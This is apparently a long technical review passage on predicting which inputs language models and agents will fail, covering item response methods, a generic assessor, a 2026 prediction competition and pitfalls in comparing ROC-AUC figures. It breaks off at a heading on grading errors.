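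They calculated ROC-AUC separately for each model, so differences between models could not raise their figures, unlike those for coding agents. When they held out 10% of the questions in a benchmark, the average was above 0.81 on all three mathematics benchmarks. For predictions on one benchmark using abilities estimated on another, they report averages of 0.77 to 0.81, but their table of individual models implies about 0.79 to 0.84. Within physics, chemistry and computer science, with different lists of abilities, ROC-AUC was 0.77 to 0.79.

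Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with three baselines. Random predictions average between 0.47 and 0.51, depending on the benchmark. The model's overall accuracy and a standard one-ability model both score exactly 0.50, as any predictor must if it gives every question the same score. Overall accuracy does this, and so does a one-ability model if it assigns every new question the same difficulty. The comparison shows that the labels contain useful information, but not that 35 abilities are better than one, since calculus questions may be harder than arithmetic questions for nearly every model. A fairer baseline would use one ability and predict each question's difficulty from the same 35 labels.

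The results are also surprisingly uniform. The 41 models range from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.1, yet their average ROC-AUCs within benchmarks all lie between 0.80 and 0.89. Each test on MATH500 used only 50 questions. For a model that fails five, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.11, and the strongest models probably fail fewer, which would make the error larger. But Zhang and colleagues report a variation between test sets of at most 0.09 for any model, so the figures need an independent check.

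*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) compares two methods more directly, on 11 collections of questions. The paper's own method predicts several characteristics of a question from its embedding and matches them with several abilities of the model. The other, from Truong and colleagues, predicts a single difficulty from the question's text.

Using several abilities gave consistently better predictions of which models would pass a given question. This makes sense, because a single difficulty puts the models in the same order on every question. A user of one model needs to rank questions for that model, and Shang and colleagues describe their method as only competitive at this on most collections.

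It also transferred poorly. When it was trained on one collection and tested on another, its ROC-AUC for ranking a model's questions was much closer to 0.5 than when it was trained and tested on the same collection. These figures overstate its typical performance because they are 90th percentiles, so about nine in ten models had a lower ROC-AUC.

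## Predicting for a model that has not been tested before

A newly released model has no record of passes and failures on which to train its own predictor. An operator could first grade the model on thousands of inputs, but this would use much of the computation that a predictor is meant to save. The operator would also have to repeat the work for every new version, and developers such as OpenAI regularly retire old versions. Item response theory needs fewer answers, but if it gives each model a single ability score, it ranks the inputs in the same order for every model.

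Researchers have also tried predicting from a small set of the new model's graded answers, which the predictor interprets using the results of earlier models. They have also tried using public information about the model, such as its name.

### One predictor for many models

In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a *generic assessor*, a single classifier that works for any model. They described each model by its results on the same reference set of about 100 inputs.

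1. The researchers choose the reference inputs from a collection that already has results for many earlier models.
2. They train a classifier on pairs of an earlier model and an input. For each pair, the classifier receives the model's 100 reference results and the features of the input, and learns to predict whether the model passed.
3. They run the new model on the 100 reference inputs and grade its answers.
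4. To score a new input, they combine the new model's 100 results with the features of that input and apply the classifier.

The method doesn't need the right answer to the new input or any earlier model's result on it. The researchers tried two kinds of features, the first 1,024 numbers of an OpenAI text embedding and the similarity between the new input's embedding and that of each reference input. The similarities more often gave better predictions.

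A toy version has three reference inputs: an arithmetic problem, a history question and a translation. Model A fails only the history question, and model B fails only the arithmetic problem. For each reference input, the predictor multiplies its similarity to the new input by the model's result on it (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). *S* is the sum of the three products. Suppose that training on earlier models produced this formula:

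P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4*S* − 2))

| New input | Similarity to arithmetic, history, translation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | *S* = 0.9, 83% | *S* = 0.2, 23% |
| History question | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | *S* = 0.3, 31% | *S* = 0.9, 83% |

The Rasch model would give A and B the same ability, because each passed two of the three references. The toy predictor ranks the two new inputs in opposite orders for A and B.

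This works only because the formula multiplies similarities by results. If a logistic regression just added a contribution from each reference result and each similarity, a model's results would raise or lower its predicted chances on all inputs together, without changing their order. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore included such products as an option. They compared classifiers on nine splits of the data and chose logistic regression for three of them, each time with the products. For the other six they chose XGBoost, which can learn such combinations without being given the products.

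### Results on held-out model families

The researchers used two collections of inputs. For HELM-Lite, which has 4,285 inputs, they used existing results from 30 models by several developers. They built the other, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 datasets with 37,529 inputs in total, and ran 14 OpenAI models on it.

To make the test hard, they held out whole families of models. The generic predictor's training data excluded Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models on HELM-Lite, and every version of GPT-4 on KindsOfReasoning. For comparison, they trained a separate predictor for each held-out model on that model's own results. On KindsOfReasoning, this required about 26,000 graded answers per model, compared with 100 for the generic predictor.

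When the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, the model-specific predictor always had a higher ROC-AUC than the generic predictor, but the gap was generally small. The generic predictor, which combines the new model's 100 reference results with results from earlier models, nearly always matched or beat two simpler baselines. One baseline learned only from the reference results, and the other learned only from the earlier models, which it treated as a single model. The paper plots the ROC-AUCs but doesn't list the values.

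Reference inputs chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen by grouping similar inputs and taking one from each group, or by a statistical method for finding inputs that represent different underlying factors. An operator can therefore choose references at random, but must use the same ones for every model, because the classifier learns what a pass on each particular reference means.

Results were much worse on new datasets. In seven further tests, the researchers left out whole kinds of task, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or legal questions. ROC-AUC generally fell, sometimes below 0.4, and no method was consistently best. In four of the seven tests, at least one of the simpler baselines beat the generic predictor.

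Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect overfitting, partly because they chose the classifier and features on validation inputs from the same datasets as the training inputs. The small number of earlier models may also have contributed. On KindsOfReasoning, the classifier trained on about 168,000 model-input pairs, but these came from only eight models, so the training data contained only eight different sets of reference results. All eight models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, while the test models were all versions of GPT-4.

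The researchers also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Even the model-specific predictors did poorly on some of the new datasets, but that may just be because text embeddings are poor features for this purpose. Predictors based on ADeLe's demand ratings later reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.75 on new benchmarks, although they used thousands of graded answers per model.

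These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest model tested was a GPT-4 preview from January 2024 and none of the models were reasoning models.

### A competition with at most 31 graded answers

A more recent test used far fewer graded answers. AI Measurement Science (AIMS), a group at Stanford University, ran a prediction competition from September to November 2026, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) accepted for its competition programme. Teams submitted programs that predicted the probability that a system answered a question correctly. The rules in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* define a system as a model together with its settings, such as the software that runs it and its reasoning effort.

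Each program receives the question's text and facts about the system, including its name, developer and release date. It may query commercial language models but may not search the web. AIMS released training data from its *Measurement Data Bank*, which contains 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. The hidden test questions come from other benchmarks. A test system can appear in the training data with its results on those 270 benchmarks, so the competition tests prediction for new combinations of system and benchmark, not only for new systems.

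A program makes its predictions before seeing any graded answers from the system on the benchmark, then again after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The graded answers and the test questions come from separate halves of the benchmark. AIMS calculates a Brier score at each stage and combines the six scores into one number, the *area under the learning curve*:

ALC = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

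B₃, for example, is the Brier score after three answers. Lower scores are better, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The number of answers roughly doubles from each stage to the next. The first and last stages each get half the weight of the others, and half of the total weight falls on predictions made after at most three answers.

The Brier score makes it very important to estimate a system's overall pass rate. If a system passes a share *a* of the questions and the program predicts the same probability *p* for all of them, the expected Brier score is

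*a*(1 − *a*) + (*p* − *a*)²

For a model that passes 80% of the questions, predicting 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting 80% every time gives 0.16. A predictor can make this improvement without knowing which questions are hard.

AIMS planned to review the leading entries from 1 December 2026. The results below come from two teams' own papers, so they do not show how the entries compare with the rest of the field.

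### Counting the system's own answers

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a program that ignores the text of the questions. It starts from an expected pass rate *m*, which counts as much as two graded answers. After *n* answers, of which *s* were correct, it predicts

P(pass) = (2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

If *m* is 60% and the system gets two of its first three answers right, the prediction is 3.2/5, or 64%. After 31 answers, the starting value has only 6% of the weight.

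In its one run on the competition's hidden data, the program had an ALC of 0.188, about 25% better than always predicting 50%. On public data, its Brier score fell from 0.253 before the first answer to 0.174 after 31 answers.

The improvement came entirely from the graded answers. The team had calculated *m* from 17.7 million public responses, using a model's average on other benchmarks when they had enough data on it. But setting *m* to 50% for every system gave an ALC of 0.1996 on the public data, slightly better than the 0.2003 from the calculated values. For 46 of the 79 combinations of system and benchmark, the team had too little data on the model and used a general average, which was close to 50%.

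After 31 randomly chosen answers, uncertainty about the pass rate should add only about 0.005 to the Brier score. Most of the remaining 0.174 therefore comes from differences between questions and between runs, which a single pass rate cannot capture. The program gives every question the same probability for a given system, so its ROC-AUC for any one system is exactly 0.5.

### Estimating accuracy from a system's name

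Before any of a new model's answers have been graded, a predictor can use only the information it already has. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the share of a benchmark's questions that a system answers correctly. The prompt contained up to eight sample questions and the system's name, developer, release date and settings. It also contained eight examples of other benchmarks, each with one system's measured accuracy.

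Their entry first moves Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, so an estimate of 90% becomes 80%. It then gives the result the same weight as four graded answers. If the system gets two of four answers right, the prediction falls to (2 + 4 × 0.8)/8, or 65%. If it gets 16 of 31 right, the prediction is 55%.

To measure how much the estimate is worth, the researchers compared it with a simple estimate from *n* graded answers, of which *k* are correct:

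(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the formula of Ergun and colleagues with *m* set to 50%. For a system that passes half of the questions, the simple estimate is typically off by 17 percentage points after four answers. Claude's estimate also had a typical error of 17 points on 277 combinations of system and benchmark from the competition's public data, compared with 20 for always guessing 50%. The researchers calculated that Claude's estimate was as useful as about four graded answers, with a 90% confidence interval from zero to ten. On 400 combinations from benchmarks they had not used while developing the program, Claude's estimate had an error of 13 points, compared with 25 for guessing 50%, and was as useful as eight graded answers.

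Language models were also good at telling which of two systems is better on a benchmark. Shan and colleagues tested this on 4,181 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each ordered 77% to 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better. These figures give more weight to benchmarks with many systems. When every benchmark counts equally, the accuracy is 71% to 75% for the language models and 63% for that assumption.

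Nearly all of Claude's advantage comes from knowing the system's name. On a larger set of combinations, Claude ordered 82.0% of the pairs correctly with the full description and 81.7% with only the name and the sample questions. In a smaller test, hiding the name, developer and release date left its estimates only slightly more accurate than a constant guess.

Names often contain clues such as a version number, a parameter count or words like "mini" and "pro". A regression that used these clues along with the developer and release date ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly, so Claude's estimates drew on more information about the systems than that. Some of it may be memorized published results, since the systems and most of the benchmarks came out before Claude's training data ends. Naming the benchmark in the prompt barely improved the estimates, but this doesn't rule out memorization, because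 Claude may have recognized the benchmark from the sample questions.

### How much the estimate improves predictions

Shan and colleagues measured the effect on their complete program in 90 simulated runs of the competition. Besides the accuracy estimate, the program can have Claude rate how hard each question is for a typical system. It also uses results from other systems and from similar questions.

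| Program | Brier score before the first answer | ALC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate from the system's own answers | 0.250 | 0.2020 |
| Complete program without Claude | 0.250 | 0.2012 |
| With question ratings | 0.244 | 0.1992 |
| With accuracy estimate | 0.221 | 0.1941 |
| With both | 0.216 | 0.1924 |

Most of the improvement from using Claude comes from the accuracy estimate, but the complete program's ALC is only about 5% lower than the simple estimate's. The benefit of a good starting estimate largely disappears after about seven answers. The reported gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same benchmarks while developing the program.

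On eight other benchmarks not used in development, the accuracy estimate made no measurable difference on average, improving the ALC on five and worsening it on three. On one of these, its Brier score before the first answer was 0.056 worse than that of a 50% guess. A language model can rank systems correctly and still misjudge how hard the whole benchmark is, which makes every system's probabilities too high or too low.

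In five trial runs on the competition's hidden benchmarks, the program with the accuracy estimate had a Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, a fifth lower than the 0.250 from guessing 50%. The estimate helped in 33 of 39 combinations of system and benchmark. The ALC was 0.158 to 0.170 in three earlier runs without the estimate and 0.159 to 0.195 in the five runs with it, but each run used different systems, so we cannot tell from these runs whether the estimate also improved the overall score. For the same reason, the ALC of 0.164 that the team's final entry had in a trial run cannot be compared directly with the 0.188 of Ergun and colleagues.

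### Systems newer than the language model

The experiments above mostly concern systems that existed when Claude's developers collected its training data, but a newly released model usually came out after that. Shan and colleagues therefore compared systems released before and after Claude's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. For the two newer language models, they used a public table of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

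The table shows the percentage of pairs each language model ordered correctly minus the percentage that sorting by release date ordered correctly, with every benchmark weighted equally.

| Language model making the estimate | Systems from before its cutoff | Systems from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (cutoff June 2024) | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (cutoff June 2026) | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

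The advantage shrinks for all three and disappears for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 keeps a 3-point advantage if every pair of systems counts equally.

A lack of information in the training data may not be the only reason Claude did worse on systems released after its training cutoff. The regression on names, developers and release dates has no such cutoff, yet it got worse by about as much. Newer systems therefore seem harder to rank from such facts in general. For systems released after the cutoff, Claude was only 3 points better than this regression, a difference that could be due to chance.

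Claude's remaining advantage over the release date also came from a fairly crude distinction. It was better at ranking systems from Anthropic and OpenAI against those from other developers, but within either group it did no better than the release date.

Claude's numerical estimates were also poor for new systems. In a pilot with 13 combinations involving systems released from June 2026 on, its typical error was 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for always guessing 50%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the value of four to eight graded answers does not apply to systems Claude has never read about.

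Published scores on other benchmarks, if they exist, are more useful for a new system. They ordered 83% of the pairs of newer systems correctly, better than any of the language models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that scores on 133 benchmarks share a lot of information, and that two underlying factors capture much of the pattern. Their method predicts a model's scores on the other benchmarks from its scores on a few.

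### Ordering systems and ordering questions

Knowing which system is better helps in choosing a system, but not in predicting which questions it will fail. Suppose someone has chosen a new system and can check 100 of its 1,000 answers. An estimate based on the system's name gives all 1,000 questions the same probability, so it cannot help them decide which 100 to check.

On four of the five large benchmarks that Shan and colleagues used, Claude's accuracy estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The ratings worked better on the fifth, IKP, a benchmark of factual questions about subjects that range from well known to obscure. This may be because a language model can often recognize an obscure subject, whereas the difficulty of a reasoning problem is less obvious from its text.

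The small effect of the ratings in the simulation fits this result. Before the first answer, and without the accuracy estimate, the program kept every rating-based prediction between 38% and 62%. Even within these limits, ratings that separated passes from failures perfectly could have lowered the Brier score to 0.14. The actual ratings lowered it only from 0.250 to 0.244.

These ratings also describe difficulty for a typical system, so the ranking of questions is the same for every system until graded answers are available. The generic predictor of Pacchiardi and colleagues can rank questions specifically for a new model, but it needs about 100 graded answers and has worked well only on familiar datasets. Clotho's scores from an open model need no graded answers from the new model, but they do not always transfer to it.

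## When two ROC-AUC figures can be compared

Two ROC-AUC figures are directly comparable if both predictors scored the same inputs for the same subject model, using the same pass and fail labels. A paired test can then show whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Figures from different papers rarely meet these conditions, so if one paper reports 0.70 and another 0.80, the difference may come from the subject models, the inputs or the labels rather than from the predictors.

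### Pooling several models

Suppose subject model A passes 80 of 100 inputs and model B passes 20 of the same 100. A predictor that uses only these averages gives every input an 80% chance of a pass for A and a 20% chance for B. *Pooled* ROC-AUC combines all 200 results. These include 100 passes and 100 failures, which form 10,000 pairs of one pass and one failure.

| Pass by | Failure by | Pairs | Credit |
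|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 (all in the right order) |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 (all tied) |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 (all tied) |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 (all in the wrong order) |

The credits add up to 8,000, so the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.80. *Per-model* ROC-AUC uses only the pairs in which the same model produced both results. Those pairs are all ties, so it is 0.50 for both A and B. A user of either model therefore cannot use the predictor to decide which inputs to check.

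Pooled ROC-AUC is a weighted average of two parts:

Pooled = *w* × (ROC-AUC within groups) + (1 − *w*) × (ROC-AUC between groups)

Here *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of medical prediction, splits ROC-AUC this way for groups of patients. In the example, the groups are the two models, *w* is 0.32, and the between-group part is 6,400 out of 6,800, or 0.94. With 50 equally accurate models, *w* would be 0.02, and the pooled figure would hardly depend on how well the predictor ranks the inputs of any single model.

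This happens with real data too. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They fitted the Rasch formula to these results, then kept the agents' abilities and replaced the task difficulties with increasingly poor substitutes.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | Pooled ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Estimated from all the results | 0.937 |
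| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| Estimated values, shuffled among the tasks | 0.610 |

If every task has the same difficulty, the formula ranks results only by the agents' abilities, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.715. Using benchmark averages instead raises it to 0.806, although these averages cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Shuffled difficulties give a lower ROC-AUC than equal ones because they add noise to the differences between agents.

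A model's average can only help if the predictor's training data includes that model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, predicted whether models would respond safely to harmful prompts in ten languages. When they held out responses at random, each model's average rate of safe responses alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.701. The figure was 0.500 when they held out whole families of models, because the new models had no averages to use and a predictor that gives every response the same overall average gets 0.500.

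### Pooling several tasks

Tasks can take the place of models when an agent attempts each task several times. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from the Django project. The same agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates has a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task.

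In a collection of about 80,000 runs by three Llama models, one predictor scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs. Its pooled ROC-AUC was 0.945. Fewer than 0.03% of the pairs compared two runs of the same model on the same task, so the pooled figure gives almost no information about how well the predictor can tell which runs of a task will fail.

How much the task and the model each help predict the result depends on the collection. In another collection, with 17 models, predicting from each task's difficulty tier and subject area gave a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.826, while predicting from the model's identity gave only 0.568. Krsteski and Meyer's agents date from 2023 to 2026 and probably differ more in ability, which would explain why ability alone gave 0.715 in their collection.

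A pre-generation predictor always has a within-task ROC-AUC of 0.50, which is fine for choosing which tasks to check. But this matters when comparing the predictor with a method that uses part of the answer, because both may have a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.85 from identifying hard tasks.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found signs in mathematics that a predictor can score well across problems without distinguishing between attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the pass rate of a problem's other attempts predicted success with a ROC-AUC of 0.873, without any information from the solution itself. Published probes that read hidden states during the reasoning have reported ROC-AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut rebuilt one such probe, which reads the first four tokens of a solution, and it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.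 In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of how strongly a model prefers its chosen tokens scored 0.799 when all questions were pooled and 0.583 within the same question. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled figure compared answers to different questions.

Many studies run each problem only once, so they have no pairs of answers to the same problem. Bulut recommends that these studies compare their method with a baseline that uses only the question. If a method that reads the answer does not beat this baseline, its ROC-AUC is no evidence that reading the answer helps.

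Pooling tasks from several benchmarks can also hide a predictor's skill. In *Messier* (2026), predictions based on the text of 9,299 agent tasks had a rank correlation of 0.484 with the tasks' difficulty, barely better than the baseline's 0.465. When difficulty was measured relative to each task's own benchmark, the correlation was 0.263 for the text-based predictor and −0.081 for the baseline. The text did help predict which tasks within a benchmark were harder, but large differences between benchmarks had obscured this.

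### Ranking inputs or ranking models

A third way to group the pairs is by input. *Question-wise* ROC-AUC measures, for each input, how well the scores separate the models that pass it from those that fail it. In the example with models A and B, suppose their results are independent. On 64 of the 100 inputs, A passes and B fails, and the reverse happens on 4. The other 32 inputs are left out because both models get the same result. The predictor that uses only the models' averages always gives A the higher score, so it ranks the two models correctly on 64 of the 68 inputs, for an average question-wise ROC-AUC of 0.94.

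The same predictor therefore has a ROC-AUC of 0.50, 0.80 or 0.94 on the same results, depending on which pairs are counted. Someone choosing a model for each input needs the question-wise figure, and someone who has already chosen a model needs the per-model figure. By contrast, a predictor that uses only the difficulty of each input may have a high per-model ROC-AUC, but its question-wise ROC-AUC is 0.50 because it gives every model the same score on a given input.

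Shang and colleagues report both question-wise and per-model ROC-AUC for their item response method with several abilities. They used collections of 436 to 29,407 questions. When they trained on 80% of a collection's questions and tested on the remaining 20%, in five rotations, both figures were high. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, several question-wise figures stayed fairly high, but the per-model figures did not. Some information about which models are stronger carried over to other collections, but information about which questions are hard mostly did not. Someone who saw only the question-wise figures could easily overestimate how well the method ranks inputs from a new collection for one model.

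The 90th percentiles that Shang and colleagues report are hard to compare with averages from other papers. If per-model figures were spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.80, the average would be 0.60 and the 90th percentile 0.76. The gap can be larger for question-wise figures. Suppose 30 models attempt each question and exactly one fails. With random scores, the failing model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the question-wise ROC-AUC is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Random scores would therefore have a 90th percentile ROC-AUC of about 0.90.

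An average ROC-AUC across models also depends on how the models are weighted. Suppose a predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.85 for a model with 500 passes and 500 failures, and 0.65 for a model with 950 passes and 50 failures. The unweighted average is 0.75. Weighting by the number of pass-failure pairs gives 0.82, because the first model has 250,000 pairs and the second has only 47,500.

### The mix of inputs

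Easy inputs can raise ROC-AUC even for a single subject model, as they did in the example with ten inputs. Suppose a predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on 50 passes and 50 failures, so it orders 1,500 of the 2,500 pairs correctly. Someone then adds 100 very easy inputs, such as requests to repeat a word. The model passes them all, and the predictor ranks them as the most likely to pass. This adds 5,000 pairs, all ordered correctly, so the ROC-AUC rises to 6,500/7,500, or 0.87, even though the predictor ranks the original inputs no better than before.

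The extra inputs also shrink the differences between predictors. A second predictor's ROC-AUC would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, and the gap between the two predictors would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03. So comparing each predictor's lead over a baseline, instead of the ROC-AUC figures themselves, does not solve the problem.

Medical statisticians know this as the effect of *case mix*. They call ROC-AUC the *c-statistic*, and often test a predictor developed in one hospital or country on patients from another. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a predictor of heart disease whose c-statistic was higher in studies with a wider range of ages, by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. A group of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds is easier to rank by risk than a group of people who are all about 60.

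A predictor's ROC-AUC can therefore be lower on a new dataset even if the predictor still works. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* distinguishes two causes of a drop: the new cases may be more alike, or the relationships that the predictor learned may no longer hold. Even when those relationships no longer hold, ROC-AUC may stay the same if the new inputs vary more in difficulty.

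### The ceiling set by random outcomes

If a subject model samples its answers, the highest ROC-AUC a predictor can expect depends on how the inputs' probabilities of failure are distributed.

The ceiling of 0.83 mentioned earlier applies when these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model runs once on each input, and the predictor knows every probability exactly. To derive it, take two random inputs and call the larger probability of failure *M* and the smaller one *m*. The pair counts towards ROC-AUC only if exactly one of the two inputs fails, which can happen in two ways:

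- The riskier input fails and the safer one passes, with probability *M*(1 − *m*) = *M* − *Mm*. The predictor has this pair in the right order.
- The safer input fails and the riskier one passes, with probability *m*(1 − *M*) = *m* − *Mm*. The predictor has this pair in the wrong order.

Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average maximum of 2/3 and an average minimum of 1/3. Their product averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The right order therefore occurs with probability 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12 and the wrong order with probability 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The expected ROC-AUC is

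(5/12) / (5/12 + 1/12) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The same reasoning gives a formula for any distribution. If *F* is the overall failure rate and *D* is the average difference in failure probability between two random inputs, then

Highest expected ROC-AUC = 0.5 + *D* / [4*F*(1 − *F*)]

For probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, *D* is 1/3 and *F* is 1/2, so the ceiling is again 0.83. If they range only from 0.25 to 0.75, *D* is 1/6 and the ceiling is 0.67.

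The formula also gives the pooled 0.80 for models A and B. Two random results come from different models half the time, and the models' failure rates differ by 0.6, so *D* is half of that, or 0.3.

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people with perfectly known risks and found similarly varied ceilings. The ROC-AUC was 0.67 when the risks formed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. Halving the evenly spread risks, so that they ranged from 0 to 0.5, lowered it from 0.83 to 0.72. A common habit of calling figures below 0.7 poor would therefore condemn some perfect predictors.

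The grading rule also affects the highest ROC-AUC a predictor can reach. If the inputs' probabilities of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this ceiling is 0.83 when each input is graded on a single run. It rises to 0.90 when an input passes if at least two of three runs are correct, because the majority result depends less on chance. A paper that uses majority labels can therefore report a higher figure than one that uses single runs, even with the same predictor, model and inputs.

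The true probabilities are unknown, but repeated runs give a rough idea of the ceiling. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed tau2-bench, which tests agents in areas such as retail and telecoms, with about four runs per model and task. Scoring each run by the failure rate of all runs of the same model on the same task gave a median ROC-AUC of 0.954 across 18 combinations of area, model and settings. This is too high, because the failure rate includes the result being predicted. Using only the other runs gave 0.855, which is probably too low, because about three runs give a poor estimate of a probability. The ceiling for predictions made in advance is probably somewhere in between.

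The formula can also help explain a drop in ROC-AUC on new inputs. Suppose a predictor's probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1 on the old inputs but only from 0.25 to 0.75 on the new ones. If the probabilities were correct on both, ROC-AUC would fall from 0.83 to 0.67 because the new inputs are more alike in how likely the model is to pass them. If it instead fell to 0.60, the mix of inputs would explain most of the drop, and errors in the predictor would explain the remaining 0.07.

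### Different models fail different inputs

Two subject models can have the same failure rate on the same inputs and still pose different prediction problems. Suppose 50 inputs are in English and 50 in Thai. Model A fails 45 of the Thai inputs and 5 of the English ones, while model B fails 25 in each language. A predictor that uses only the language, and rates Thai inputs as more likely to fail, has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B. Its scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the models.

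*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that ROC-AUC figures cannot be directly compared between image classifiers when they measure how well each classifier's uncertainty estimates predict its own mistakes. Each classifier makes different mistakes, so the labels used to compute ROC-AUC differ between classifiers. The paper contrasts this with detecting images from a different dataset, where the comparison is valid because the labels don't depend on the classifier's mistakes.

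Equal figures can mislead for the same reason. A ROC-AUC of 0.80 is close to the best possible for a model with a ceiling of 0.83, but leaves much room for improvement if the model's results hardly vary between runs.

A figure for one subject model is still useful to someone who uses that model. If a predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 on model A and 0.70 on model B, both measured on the inputs a company receives, the company can catch A's failures more easily with that predictor. This result applies only to those two pairings of model and predictor. It does not show that A contains more information about its own limits, or that a method tested only on A is better than one tested only on B.

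### What the test holds out

A predictor's ROC-AUC also depends on how much related information was in its training data. The table lists the usual ways of dividing the results and the claim each one supports.

| Held out | What the predictor may have seen | Claim that the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single results | The same model on other inputs, and other models on the same input | It can fill gaps in a table of results |
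| Inputs | The same model on other inputs from the same datasets | It can predict a known model's results on new inputs of a familiar kind |
| Datasets | The same model on other datasets | It can predict a known model's results on unfamiliar inputs |
| Models | Other models on the same inputs | It can predict a new model's results on an existing benchmark |
| Inputs and models | Other models on other inputs | It can predict a new model's results on new inputs of a familiar kind |

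The rows are not interchangeable. For example, a predictor that looks up the share of earlier models that passed each input can do very well when only single results or models are missing, because that share is a good measure of difficulty. It has no stored share for new inputs, so it must give them all the same score, and its per-model ROC-AUC is 0.50.

On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' predictor had a higher ROC-AUC for new agents than for new tasks. But it beat the baseline by only 0.078 for new agents, compared with 0.123 for new tasks, because the baseline for new agents was a lookup of this kind and already did well.

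Predicting results on an entirely new dataset is usually much harder than predicting them on new inputs from a dataset used in training, as the results for the generic predictors showed. Krsteski and Meyer found the same for agent tasks, where they measured the rank correlation between their predictions and each task's difficulty relative to its benchmark. Their best set of features reached a correlation of 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the whole benchmark was new.

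The name of a split does not always show how hard it is. A "new" model may be a slightly updated version of one in the training data, so holding out its whole family is a stricter test. A predictor meant for next year's models and a user's own inputs needs a test that holds out both models and inputs. If those inputs are also of an unfamiliar kind, the test should hold out models and whole datasets together.

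### Near-duplicates and tuning

If the collection contains several versions of the same question, a random split can put some in the training data and others in the test set. Suppose a predictor has no skill on new questions, and the test set has 50 passes and 50 failures. For 20 of the passes and 20 of the failures, the training data contain a reworded copy with the same result. The predictor copies the results for those 40 inputs and gives the other 60 the same middling score. Of the 2,500 pairs of a pass and a failure, 1,600 are in the right order and 900 are tied, so the ROC-AUC is 0.82.

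To prevent this, researchers should put all versions of a question in either the training set or the test set. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept all repeated runs of a task together in this way. But related tasks can also share information. In one of their experiments, a probe could identify a task's software project almost perfectly from the hidden states. If tasks from one project are in both sets, a probe can learn the project's failure rate and use it on the test tasks. Keeping each project's tasks in one set would test whether the probe has learned more than these failure rates.

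Choosing the layer, features, classifier or prompt that scores best on the test set inflates the ROC-AUC, so a published figure may depend on how many versions the researchers tried.

A predictor may also use information that would not exist yet in real use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that predicts an agent's failure a quarter of the way through a run. Its ROC-AUC was 0.630, but the quarter point can't be known until the run ends, and the run's final length is related to failure. When they applied the monitor after a fixed number of steps that covered a similar amount of the run, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.566.

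### Errors in grading

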